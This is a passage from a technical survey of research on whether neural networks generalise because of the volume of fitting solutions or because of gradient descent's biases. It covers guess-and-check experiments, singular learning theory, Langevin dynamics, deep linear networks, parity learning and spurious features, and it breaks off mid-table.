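Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD on small image tasks and found that networks with the same loss had similar test accuracy under both methods. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of this agreement to SGD's initial weights.

Peleg and Hein tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 handwritten digits from MNIST, all 0s or 7s. They used SGD to find 2,000 networks that fit these digits, and guess and check to find another 2,000. When they drew each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they instead scaled each layer's initial weights in the usual way, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check stayed about the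 same.

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the output and leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the scale of the weights cannot affect guess and check. It does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny once the network fits the examples. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples.

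Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit all the training examples, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. The final networks were not noticeably different from those that SGD reached from random weights. SGD therefore moved from typical fitting solutions to better ones, which suggests that the better ones occupy only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the training data.

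A defender of the volume hypothesis could object that the comparison is unfair, because a larger margin keeps lowering the loss after the network has classified every training example correctly, whereas guess and check stops at the first network that fits the data. Peleg and Hein partly answer this objection with networks trained by SGD for only one pass through the data. After adjusting for the scale of the weights, these networks had losses similar to those of the guess-and-check networks, and at equal loss they had better average test accuracy.

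Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. SGD generalised better in wider networks, while the generalisation of guess and check and the probability that a random network fits the data barely changed. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Extra layers made guess and check generalise worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed level, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

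Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width improves guess and check too, because wider random networks did better at the same loss. But comparing losses across widths requires adjusting for scale. Chiang and colleagues did this by dividing the output by a measure of the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided it by the steepest rate at which the output changed with the input at any image in the data, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein base their own conclusions about width mainly on average test accuracy, which doesn't need this adjustment.

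### Larger training sets

All of Peleg and Hein's comparisons used at most 32 training examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used larger training sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) and reached a more favourable conclusion about volume. They used a method from molecular simulation to estimate the volume that networks occupy at each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy is the logarithm of this volume. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), covers four tasks and reports that typical low-loss networks generally outperform those that SGD finds.

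This supports the claim that most of the low-loss volume generalises, but it doesn't show that SGD reaches typical solutions. If typical solutions are better than the ones SGD finds, SGD is finding less typical ones. The advantage of typical solutions was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the tasks it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

In related work on tasks where networks grok, typical solutions had a larger advantage than in the earlier study. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient-based training can leave a network stuck in a solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalise, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid in a disordered state. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks on modular arithmetic after they have also memorised new noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept a test accuracy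 of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, fell to about 75%.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so they measured solution volumes for training sets of intermediate size. They trained convolutional networks to classify images into ten categories. The weights were all +1 or −1, and the base model had about 76,000 of them. Guess and check would be hopeless here, because random outputs fit even 30 examples only once in 10³⁰ draws.

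Instead, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weight settings. It keeps a running estimate g of the volume at each combination of training and test accuracy, and flips a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from one combination to another with probability

min(1, g(old)/g(new))

After each step, the algorithm raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true volumes. In the runs with 600 examples, this took between 304 and 645 hours.

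Among networks that fit all the training data, most of the volume lay in a narrow range of test accuracies. For the base model, the table gives the most common accuracy for random sampling and the average accuracy for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD.

| data set | examples | random sampling | gradient descent | SGD | lead of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 points |
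| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 points |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 27.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 14.4 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 9.1 points |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as data increase. Most of their other comparisons showed a similar trend, but for a deeper network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

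The shrinking lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap in accuracy must eventually shrink if both methods approach perfect accuracy with enough data. The ratio of their error rates did not shrink consistently. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent stayed at least 5 percentage points ahead in every comparison, so typical solutions never did as well as trained ones in these experiments.

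The earlier studies differ in more than the amount of data. Yang and colleagues used continuous weights and different tasks. Wider networks improved random sampling in the binary-weight experiments but not in Peleg and Hein's.

### Theorems about width and depth

Alexander and colleagues prove that whether solution volume predicts what training finds can depend on the shape of the network. They study matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices must reproduce an unknown matrix. In their experiments, the unknown matrix is 5 × 5, and the training data consist of 15 weighted sums of its 25 entries. Many matrices fit these sums, but the true matrix has low rank, which here means that all its rows are multiples of one another. A learner generalises if its matrix also matches the true matrix in the ten directions that the data leave undetermined.

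The first theorem concerns width. In a two-layer network with no activation function, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of products of weights, one per hidden unit. As the width grows, these entries behave like independent Gaussians. Knowing 15 weighted sums of independent Gaussians with equal variance gives no information about the ten perpendicular directions, so in the limit of large width, guess and check generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the gap between their success probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The theorem also covers deeper networks and activations such as tanh that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z).

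In the two-layer case without an activation, gradient descent provably recovers the low-rank matrix if it starts from small weights and the measurements are suitably informative. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

However, the proof for gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights to shrink very quickly with width, whereas the theorem about guess and check keeps it fixed before the usual scaling. The comparison therefore changes the starting distribution as well as the method. The guess and check theorem also keeps the required fit to the data constant as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out good generalisation if wider networks must fit the data more closely. A separate result rules this out under stronger assumptions.

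Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to a matrix of rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, nearly all the weights that fit the data generalise. For Gaussian weights rescaled so that the product has size 1, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In this setting, volume alone can explain generalisation.

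The theorem depends on the architecture matching the target, because deep products favour rank one and the theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one. That preference could hurt when the target has a higher rank. Peleg and Hein found that depth harmed guess and check on images, which is compatible with the theorem because the tasks and networks are so different.

In the experiments with 5 × 5 matrices, guess and check generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with the leaky ReLU activation, which the theorems do not cover.

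### Noisy training on a sparse parity

Langevin training brings gradients and volume together in one method. It is full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise added to each step. If it runs for long enough with small enough steps, the weights reach an equilibrium in which their probability density is proportional to

initial density × exp(−(average squared error)/(2κ²))

where κ sets the strength of the noise. At equilibrium, the starting point and the path no longer matter. The probability of each solution depends only on its volume under the initial distribution and on how well it fits.

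In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks this way on the parity of 4 out of 35 bits. Each network had 512 ReLU units and trained for up to 7.5 million steps on 10 to 10,000 examples. They then compared each network's test error with three approximate predictions of the equilibrium.

The simplest prediction assumes infinite width. Under the usual scaling of the output, each unit's weights keep their initial distribution, and the network behaves like a kernel method. Its predicted performance improves smoothly as the number of examples grows, with no sudden learning. Kernel methods need on the order of nᵏ examples to learn a k-bit parity, which suggests that the solution volume of a sparse parity depends heavily on width, and that the 2⁻⁴⁷ assumed above may be far too large for a wide network.

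A mean-field approximation keeps the width finite but replaces the interactions between units with their average effect. Like the real networks, it has a sudden transition. With too few examples or too much noise, the weights stay close to their initial distribution, but past a threshold they align with the four relevant bits. The approximation roughly predicts where the transition happens but greatly underestimates how much the network improves afterwards.

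In the trained networks, only 9 of the 512 units became strongly correlated with the parity, and these units had much larger weights on the relevant bits. The mean-field approximation misses this specialisation because it draws every unit from the same distribution and lets the units affect each other only through their average. Göring and colleagues therefore gave each input bit its own weight variance, which the model adjusts. When the weights on a bit grow, the penalty on them weakens, so they can grow further. With this change, the predictions closely matched the trained networks across training-set sizes and noise levels.

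The result suggests that an equilibrium description can work for a sparse parity, even though a random network almost never computes one. But the modified model doesn't calculate the solution volume directly. Its adjustable variances imitate a process that Göring and colleagues attribute to training, in which units that start out slightly better aligned receive larger updates. They also solved the model's equations by running Langevin steps, with a learning-rate schedule matched to the real networks. If those steps were too few to reach equilibrium, the prediction and the experiment could share an error.

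For parities over many bits, training should give very different results from equilibrium. With weak enough noise and enough data, the equilibrium favours networks that compute the parity, because the penalty for a poor fit outweighs these networks' tiny volume. But Abbe and Sandon's lower bounds show that noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources stays near chance on such targets. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose similarly consider Langevin training a fair sampler only after unrealistically long runs.

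### The volume around a trained network

Researchers cannot measure the total volume of all solutions for a real network, but they can estimate the volume around one trained network. Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in random directions, measure how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a small threshold, and combine these distances into an estimate of the volume. The learning coefficient is a related measure of how quickly such a volume shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller.

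For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing weights in this region at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Guess and check would never find it, but the estimate doesn't show whether the region is large compared with those around other solutions.

Scherlis and Belrose made a more relevant comparison between two image classifiers, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by also rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images. Both reached a low loss on the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended up with a smaller volume around its solution. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, before it began to overfit.

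This agrees with the prediction that bad solutions occupy less volume. But it does not show that volume determined the outcome, because the poisoned network had a different training objective. The method measures only one connected region, and the same behaviour may occur in many others. The researchers also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would be close to the probability that SGD produces it.

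## Joining the Bayesian account of volume to gradient descent

The guess-and-check experiments compared the volumes of different solutions at one required level of fit. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, describes how such volumes shrink as the required fit becomes stricter. Its theorems are about Bayesian learners, which weigh all parameter settings at once. Using them to explain trained networks requires a further argument that SGD ends up at parameter settings similar to those a Bayesian learner favors.

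### How fast volume shrinks

Let v(ε) be the share of parameter space, under the initial weight distribution, where the loss is within ε of its minimum. If the loss is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then for small ε

v(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

up to powers of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more volume remains as the allowed error shrinks.

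If a single weight w is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is w², the loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε, so v(ε) = √ε and λ = ½. With two weights and loss a² + b², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each weight that the data determine adds ½, so an ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

The loss a²b² also has two weights, but its λ is only ½. It is the average squared error of a tiny network that outputs a·b·x when the correct output is always 0 and x has variance 1. The network is right whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines instead of a point. The loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √ε, which gives

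v(ε) = √ε·(1 + ln(1/√ε))

| loss | share of space within 10⁻⁴ | share within 10⁻⁶ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.1% | ½ |
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.79% | ½ |

The logarithm comes from the crossing, where the low-loss region is widest. Neural networks have many such places. For example, if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A network's λ can therefore be far below d/2.

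### What a Bayesian learner comes to favour

A Bayesian learner computes its posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each weight setting by the probability that setting gave to the data. Here the prior is the distribution of initial weights. After m examples, the data have mostly ruled out settings whose average loss is more than about 1/m above the minimum. The remaining settings hold about v(1/m) of the prior probability, which is roughly m^(−λ).

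Watanabe's theorem makes this exact for large m. Minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to the data, known as the free energy, is

m × (lowest average loss) + λ·log m

plus smaller terms. The expected error on new data, measured as the gap between the predicted and true distributions, is about λ/m.

The same formula holds near each fitting solution, with a local value of λ. Suppose two regions fit equally well and have λ = 2 and λ = 3. The odds in favour of the first grow in proportion to m. Even if the first region's constant c is a million times smaller, the two regions have equal weight at around a million examples, and the first outweighs the second after that.

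With enough data, fit matters more than λ, because the penalty for extra loss grows in proportion to m, while the penalty for λ grows only as log m. A region with 0.01 more loss but a λ smaller by 5 has the lower total penalty up to about 4,200 examples, after which the learner switches to the more accurate region. Bayesian learning can therefore also have sudden stages, but they occur as data is added rather than as training continues.

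According to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but its main limitation is that we don't yet know whether it predicts what gradient descent selects. Watanabe's conditions also require an analytic loss, which ReLU networks don't have, and a model that can represent the truth exactly.

### Signs of a connection in trained networks

Researchers estimate the local λ of a trained network by running noisy gradient descent around its weights and measuring how far the loss rises on average. According to Levine, when they repeat this throughout training, the estimate jumps at particular moments, which researchers interpret as the network forming a new piece of internal structure. Most of this evidence comes from small networks.

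*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token. Its theory predicts that, at around 300 training examples, the posterior switches abruptly from networks that attend to all positions equally to networks that attend to the right one. Both Bayesian sampling and training with Adam confirmed the transition. The paper defines the most probable pattern under the posterior separately from whether an optimiser reaches it.

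Free energy has been less useful for predicting when a network changes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks on modular addition, of which 168 grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long grokking took. In a second task, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

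### Whether SGD moves towards singular points

Critics accept Watanabe's theorem but see no mechanism that would draw SGD to singular points. They can see why SGD would favour broad basins, but the singular point of the loss a²b², where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross, isn't a separate basin. The loss is zero all along both lines, so the population gradient never pushes the weights along either line towards the crossing.

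Sampling noise can supply the push. Train the network a·b·x on one example at a time with the loss ½(y − abx)², and let q be the current error times x. SGD then changes a to a + ηqb and b to b + ηqa, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²q²) × old (a² − b²)

In the limit of very small steps, this difference never changes. With real steps and noisy labels, q keeps fluctuating after the network has fitted the target, so the difference keeps shrinking. SGD moves along the line until |a| = |b|, which on the two lines happens only where they cross. If η = 0.01 and q² averages 1, shrinking the difference a hundredfold takes about 46,000 steps.

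This is a mechanism, but λ doesn't drive it. *Learning the identity* (2026) considers the same network with x plus noise as its label, so the best solutions form the curve ab = 1. Gradient flow stops wherever it reaches the curve, whereas SGD drifts along it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, as the identity above implies. Every point on this curve has λ = ½. The low-loss band is about 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, ¼), so volume mildly favours the same points, but SGD's preference for them is far stronger.

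The noise can also disappear. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) compares SGD with the Bayesian posterior on losses with one or two parameters. In one, a valley of solutions leads to a more singular point, and the loss rises quadratically across the valley. SGD zigzagged across the valley and ended near the singular point, as the posterior does. In another, the valley is flat to higher order in every direction. SGD runs stopped at points all along it, while the posterior gradually concentrated on the singular point.

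The reason is that, in these models, the variance of SGD's noise near a solution is proportional to the curvature of the loss. For example, in a network with output a²b²x, the components of the gradient contain the factors ab² and a²b. Both factors are zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, so every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero there. SGD lingers in such regions because its updates vanish, which is different from moving toward the region with the smallest λ.

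The one-dimensional runs also matched the posterior only some of the time. With a large enough learning rate, they escaped from a sharp minimum to a flatter one. When both minima were degenerate, no run left the less degenerate one during the simulation.

Langevin dynamics, which adds equal Gaussian noise in all directions, doesn't get stuck in this way. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, works out how the weights move along a set of zero-loss solutions when the gradient is strong compared with the noise. For the loss a²b², suppose the weights start on the line b = 0. Small noise in b spreads them over a band whose width is proportional to 1/|a|, so the band is wider near the crossing with the line a = 0. This pushes a by −1/a on average. The push grows without limit as a approaches zero, and the weights get trapped at the crossing.

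For the loss a⁴b², the process moves along the line b = 0, where λ = ½, until it meets the line a = 0, where λ = ¼, and then stays on that line. Larsson obtains the same bias towards more singular regions for any non-negative analytic loss. This is the best mechanism proposed so far. However, the process can still reach only solutions connected to its starting point by a path of zero loss, and the proof identifies a candidate for the limiting motion but does not establish convergence to it. The theorem also does not cover noise proportional to the curvature, which SGD often has.

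Even the claim that Langevin dynamics samples the posterior may not always hold. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that the usual convergence guarantees assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. The estimates of λ come from the same samplers.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose a middle position in *Almost Bayesian* (2025). They model late SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose geometry is set by the local λ, and derive a steady state that resembles the posterior corrected for how accessible each region is. They trained many identical networks on a small two-class problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than Bayesian sampling did, and the correction removed nearly all of the difference. But they chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory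 with SGD's distribution, so the close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The theory also assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state.

### The argument from parity

Parity is a harder case for the view that SGD approximates Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner would need only a modest number of examples to learn parities over many bits, but SGD never gets near the solutions, so a better account of its noise in that region wouldn't help.

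The argument extends from parity to other tasks. Gradient training can find an algorithm only if it can get there through simpler pieces, each easy enough to find and each lowering the loss once found. Parities over parts of S don't lower the loss, so they can't be those pieces. If predicting text involves computations that also lack useful intermediate stages, a trained model may learn a roundabout method that has them and never find the one a Bayesian learner would prefer.

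One reply is that parity may not be typical. Much of what we know about human thinking looks highly parallel, and real data often contain easier versions of a problem alongside the hard ones. The argument's strength depends on how common parity-like steps are, which it doesn't establish. I also think it applies less to choices within a small region of parameter space, where SGD may already have found all the necessary pieces and may still resemble a Bayesian learner.

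In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues look for the source of the difficulty by studying tree tensor networks, in which each node multiplies the outputs of the nodes below it. Gradient descent can't efficiently learn parities with such a network, even though the network can compute the parity of all n bits. Yet they prove that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum is a global one, provided that its weights are the smallest that compute the same function.

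The obstacle they identify is a very flat saddle, a point in parameter space where the network gives the same output for every input. Some path from this point lowers the loss, but the gradient gives little indication of it, because within a small distance r the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For n = 64 and r = 0.1, that bound is 10⁻³³ times the constant.

### A staircase that can be solved exactly

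Deep linear networks also pass saddles during training, and their training is simple enough to solve. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss is non-convex because the weights multiply each other.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the dynamics in 2013. They split the target matrix into modes, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the initial weights line up with these directions, every mode learns independently. In a two-layer network, a mode has one weight in each layer, u and v, and contributes ½(s − uv)² to the loss. Gradient flow gives

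τu′ = v(s − uv) and τv′ = u(s − uv)

where τ sets the time scale. If u and v start equal, the learned strength a = uv follows

τa′ = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, fastest at a = s/2, and slow again near s. Starting from a₀, the mode is half learned at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). With τ = 1, a₀ = 10⁻⁶ and three modes, the loss starts at 7 and falls in three steps:

| strength s | half learned at | time from 10% to 90% | loss afterwards |
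|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0 |

Between steps, the network has learned the strongest modes and almost nothing of the rest, which places it near a saddle. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the wait near each saddle grows as the logarithm of one over the initial size, while the duration of each jump doesn't depend on the initial size. These waits are short compared with those for large leaps, which grow as a power.

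Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that modes still appear from strongest to weakest under SGD, but usually later than under gradient descent. Without label noise, SGD's noise along a mode in a two-layer network peaks when the mode is half learned and vanishes once learning is complete. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) similarly finds that the noise adds a temporary penalty to the loss, and that this penalty peaks as a small linear network passes each saddle.

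### Opposing staircases

In the open problem "Opposing staircases" (September 2026), Levine proposes connecting the Bayesian account of volume to gradient descent first in deep linear networks, because the path of gradient descent is known exactly there and algebraic geometry can supply the volumes. Levine asks whether a quantity like λ steps up as the loss steps down from saddle to saddle.

The usual λ doesn't apply here because it isn't defined at a saddle. For one mode, the loss at the saddle u = v = 0 is ½s². Nearby, the loss is approximately ½s² − s·uv, which is lower wherever u and v have the same sign, and that region is half of any small square around the saddle. The volume where the loss is at most ε above the saddle's is therefore at least half the square for every ε > 0. It doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so it gives no exponent to use as λ.

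Levine suggests, as one candidate, counting only the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For the single mode, this requires |uv| to be at most about ε/s, and the volume shrinks as ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum uv = s, the exponent is ½, so in this smallest network the candidate exponent falls as the loss falls.

The two-sided exponent also fails in larger networks. Around any saddle, the points with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface one dimension smaller than the parameter space. A layer of thickness proportional to ε around that surface has a volume at least proportional to ε, so the two-sided exponent can't exceed 1. In two-layer linear networks it equals 1 at every saddle, which makes the second staircase flat until the last step. A successful invariant would have to treat the downhill directions differently.

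One option is to remove them. If the hidden layer has only k units, the network can't learn another mode, so the k-th saddle becomes a minimum. For d inputs and d outputs, λ is then k(2d − k)/2. With d = 100, this gives 99.5, 198 and 295.5 for the first three modes, so λ does increase. Lakkapragada estimated λ for such networks after training and found the predicted curve, with coefficients 13% to 14% too low. But those were separate networks, and the formula largely counts their free parameters. It doesn't measure the volume around a saddle that a single larger network passes during training.

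Levine recommends running the existing estimator of λ along a simulated staircase as a simple first check. The estimator gives a number at any point, but near a saddle its samples can drift to lower loss, and the number then no longer measures how a volume shrinks. The same problem affects the reported jumps in estimated λ during training, since a network partway through training is rarely at a minimum.

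A proof for deep linear networks would not cover parity. As Furman and colleagues note, these networks contain no hard-to-learn targets, and each mode develops without help from the others. Tree tensor networks do contain hard-to-learn targets, but nobody has yet solved their training dynamics as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli did for deep linear networks.

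## Experiments in which several solutions fit the data

The training dynamics of such networks have not been solved exactly, so researchers rely mostly on experiments to find out which solution gradient descent selects. Several groups have trained networks on data that two or more solutions fit, then tested them on inputs where those solutions disagree. The results are hard to interpret because the solution with the stronger gradient signal often also occupies more volume in parameter space.

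### Two functions that agree in training

Suppose the label is x₂, and the training set consists of all n-bit inputs whose first bit is +1. The product x₁x₂ equals x₂ on these inputs, so it fits equally well, but the two functions give opposite answers on every unseen input.

In a very wide network with fixed random hidden weights of typical size 1/√n, a typical hidden unit has a Fourier coefficient of order 1/√n on x₂ but only of order 1/n on x₁x₂, because the latter depends on the product of two small weights. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, starting from zero, the network's coefficient on each function grows at a rate proportional to the hidden units' average squared coefficient on that function, which is about n times larger for x₂. Once the network fits the data, its two coefficients add up to 1, and the one on x₂ is about n/(n + 1). For n = 50 that is about 0.98,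 so on an unseen input with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1 the network outputs about 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, which is close to the value of x₂.

Random sampling gives the same answer. If the output weights are random, the network's two coefficients are independent Gaussians, and their variances also differ by a factor of about n. Among the draws in which the coefficients add up to 1, the average share of x₂ is again about n/(n + 1). If gradient descent starts from random output weights instead of zero, its solutions also have the same spread as the sampled ones. In this model, no test on unseen inputs can be used to determine whether signal or volume selected the solution.

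Training real networks also changes their hidden weights, which can break the match, but the two accounts still often make the same prediction. A common measure of simplicity is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over inputs. It is 1 for x₂, 2 for x₁x₂ and k for a parity of k bits. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that random Transformers are more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than random LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, and that trained Transformers have a similar bias. If a trained Transformer learns the less sensitive of two functions that fit the data, the reason could be that such functions take up more of parameter space, that training reaches them more easily, or both.

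### Rival parities

Paren built data sets from several parities on separate blocks of bits. Each parity uses half the bits in its block and matches the label with a chosen probability. Longer blocks make a parity harder to find, so Paren could vary each parity's difficulty and reliability independently.

In one experiment, the parity of an 8-bit block matched the label 85% of the time. A rival parity, on a separate block of 6 to 12 bits, matched it between 50% (chance) and 100% of the time. The less reliable parity was always wrong when the more reliable one was, so combining them brought no benefit. With at least 80,000 examples, fully connected networks and Transformers both learned the more reliable parity in every case, even when it was the longer one. With 80,000 examples and a perfect rival, a network that relied on the 8-bit parity would have had to memorise about 12,000 exceptions.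 Both accounts could predict this outcome, since the longer parity was still short enough to find and solutions that memorise thousands of exceptions presumably take up very little volume.

Paren combined five weak parities, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. A majority vote of the weak parities is right only 68% of the time. The networks seemed to learn shorter parities more often. After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% accuracy, but they had difficulty using the reliable parity once its block was long enough.

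Competition from the weak parities may not explain this, because their blocks also add bits that a search for the reliable parity has to rule out. The table counts the possible sets of relevant bits for a learner that knows how many bits are relevant but not which block contains them.

| block length of each weak parity | longest reliable block learned | candidates | shortest reliable block missed | candidates |
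|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12 bits | 74,613 | 14 bits | 346,104 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 20,475 | 10 bits | 142,506 |
| 6 bits | 8 bits | 73,815 | 10 bits | 658,008 |

The networks learned the reliable parity when there were fewer than about 75,000 candidates and missed it when there were more than about 140,000, so the results might have been similar if the short blocks had been pure noise. A control with uninformative short blocks would settle this. Even then, the pattern fits both the gradient account and the volume account, because extra bits weaken the gradient signal and also shrink the volume of networks that ignore them.

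Memorisation is a rival solution even when there is only one parity. On 2,400 examples of a parity with an 18-bit block, Paren's Transformer reached 99% accuracy in training but only 54% on new inputs. There are 48,620 possible parities of this kind, so the examples were far more than enough to identify the right one. If networks with chance accuracy fit m random labels with probability 2⁻ᵐ, the parity would occupy most of the parameter volume that fits the data, unless random Transformers compute it less than once in 2²⁴⁰⁰ draws, a frequency nobody has measured.

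More data sometimes made learning worse. In 10,000 steps, the Transformer learned a 16-bit block from 8,000 repeated examples, but on fresh data it stayed at chance for blocks of 12 bits or more. The volume of wrong solutions that fit doesn't explain this, because extra examples can only reduce it. But when the Transformer failed on fresh data, it hadn't fit the data at all, and with more steps, larger data sets did allow it to learn longer parities. The failures are therefore evidence more about how fast it learns than about which fitting solution it learns.

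Paren's comparison between architectures is also loosely controlled. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and were trained with different regularisation and learning rates. All the runs used Adam or a variant of it, so they do not show what plain SGD would do.

### Spurious features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used SGD to train two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on fresh data. The data contained a core feature, which always equals the label, and a simpler spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction r of examples. The features were either parities or staircase functions turned into ±1 labels, and the two features depended on separate input bits.

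The first gradient is already larger on the bits of the simpler feature. Suppose there are 51 bits, the spurious feature is a parity of two of them, and the core feature is a parity of four others. If the two features agree on r = 90% of examples, their correlation is c = 2r − 1 = 0.8. For a ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, the first gradient is then about 0.045 in size on each spurious bit and 0.002 on each core bit. The spurious bits have the larger gradient whenever r is above about 51%.

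Learning the spurious parity then weakens the signal for the core one. A network that has learned only the spurious parity minimizes the square loss by outputting c times that parity. Subtracting this output from the label multiplies the gradient on the core bits by 1 − c². The variance of the sampling noise is multiplied by about the same factor, so the number of examples needed to detect the core bits grows as 1/(1 − c²). The network therefore needs 1.2 times as many examples at r = 70%, 2.8 times as many at 90% and 25 times as many at 99%.

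The experiments used a different loss but showed a similar pattern. Qiu and colleagues found that the time to learn the core feature changed little until r passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Simpler spurious features delayed learning more, but even those almost as complex as the core feature slowed it. The networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at r = 99%. On fresh data, only the core feature can bring the loss to zero, so these runs show the order in which networks learn the features, not a choice between two solutions that fit. With limited data, a network can instead memorise the exceptions to the spurious feature, and in that setting the delay led to worse performance.

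Some hidden units specialised in the spurious bits and others in the core bits, and those for the spurious bits remained after the network had learned the core feature. They seem to remain because of the path that training took, but the loss may also favour keeping them, because the spurious feature makes the network more confident on most examples.

### Noisy inputs and a trap

A network can also learn a simpler function than the target because the simpler function predicts the labels better. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on inputs whose bits had each been flipped with some probability, but computed the labels from the original bits. They then tested whether the network had learned the target function for clean inputs.

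When an input is noisy, the best prediction is the more likely label of the original input, given the noisy one. For a parity, this rule is the parity itself. For most random functions, it is a different and usually less sensitive function. Across 3,200 random functions of a few relevant bits out of 10, Transformers predicted the labels of noisy inputs nearly as well as possible, but they recovered the target only when the best noisy rule was close to it. When the two differ, the loss itself favors the noisy rule, so neither gradient signal nor volume is needed to decide between them.

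Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target that was almost tied with its rival. Their trap function is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and each bit is flipped with probability 20%. Working through the probabilities gives a rival that also answers 1 when two bits are 1:

| | target | rival |
|---|---|---|
| answers 1 when the number of 1s is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
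| error on noisy inputs | 38.0% | 37.6% |
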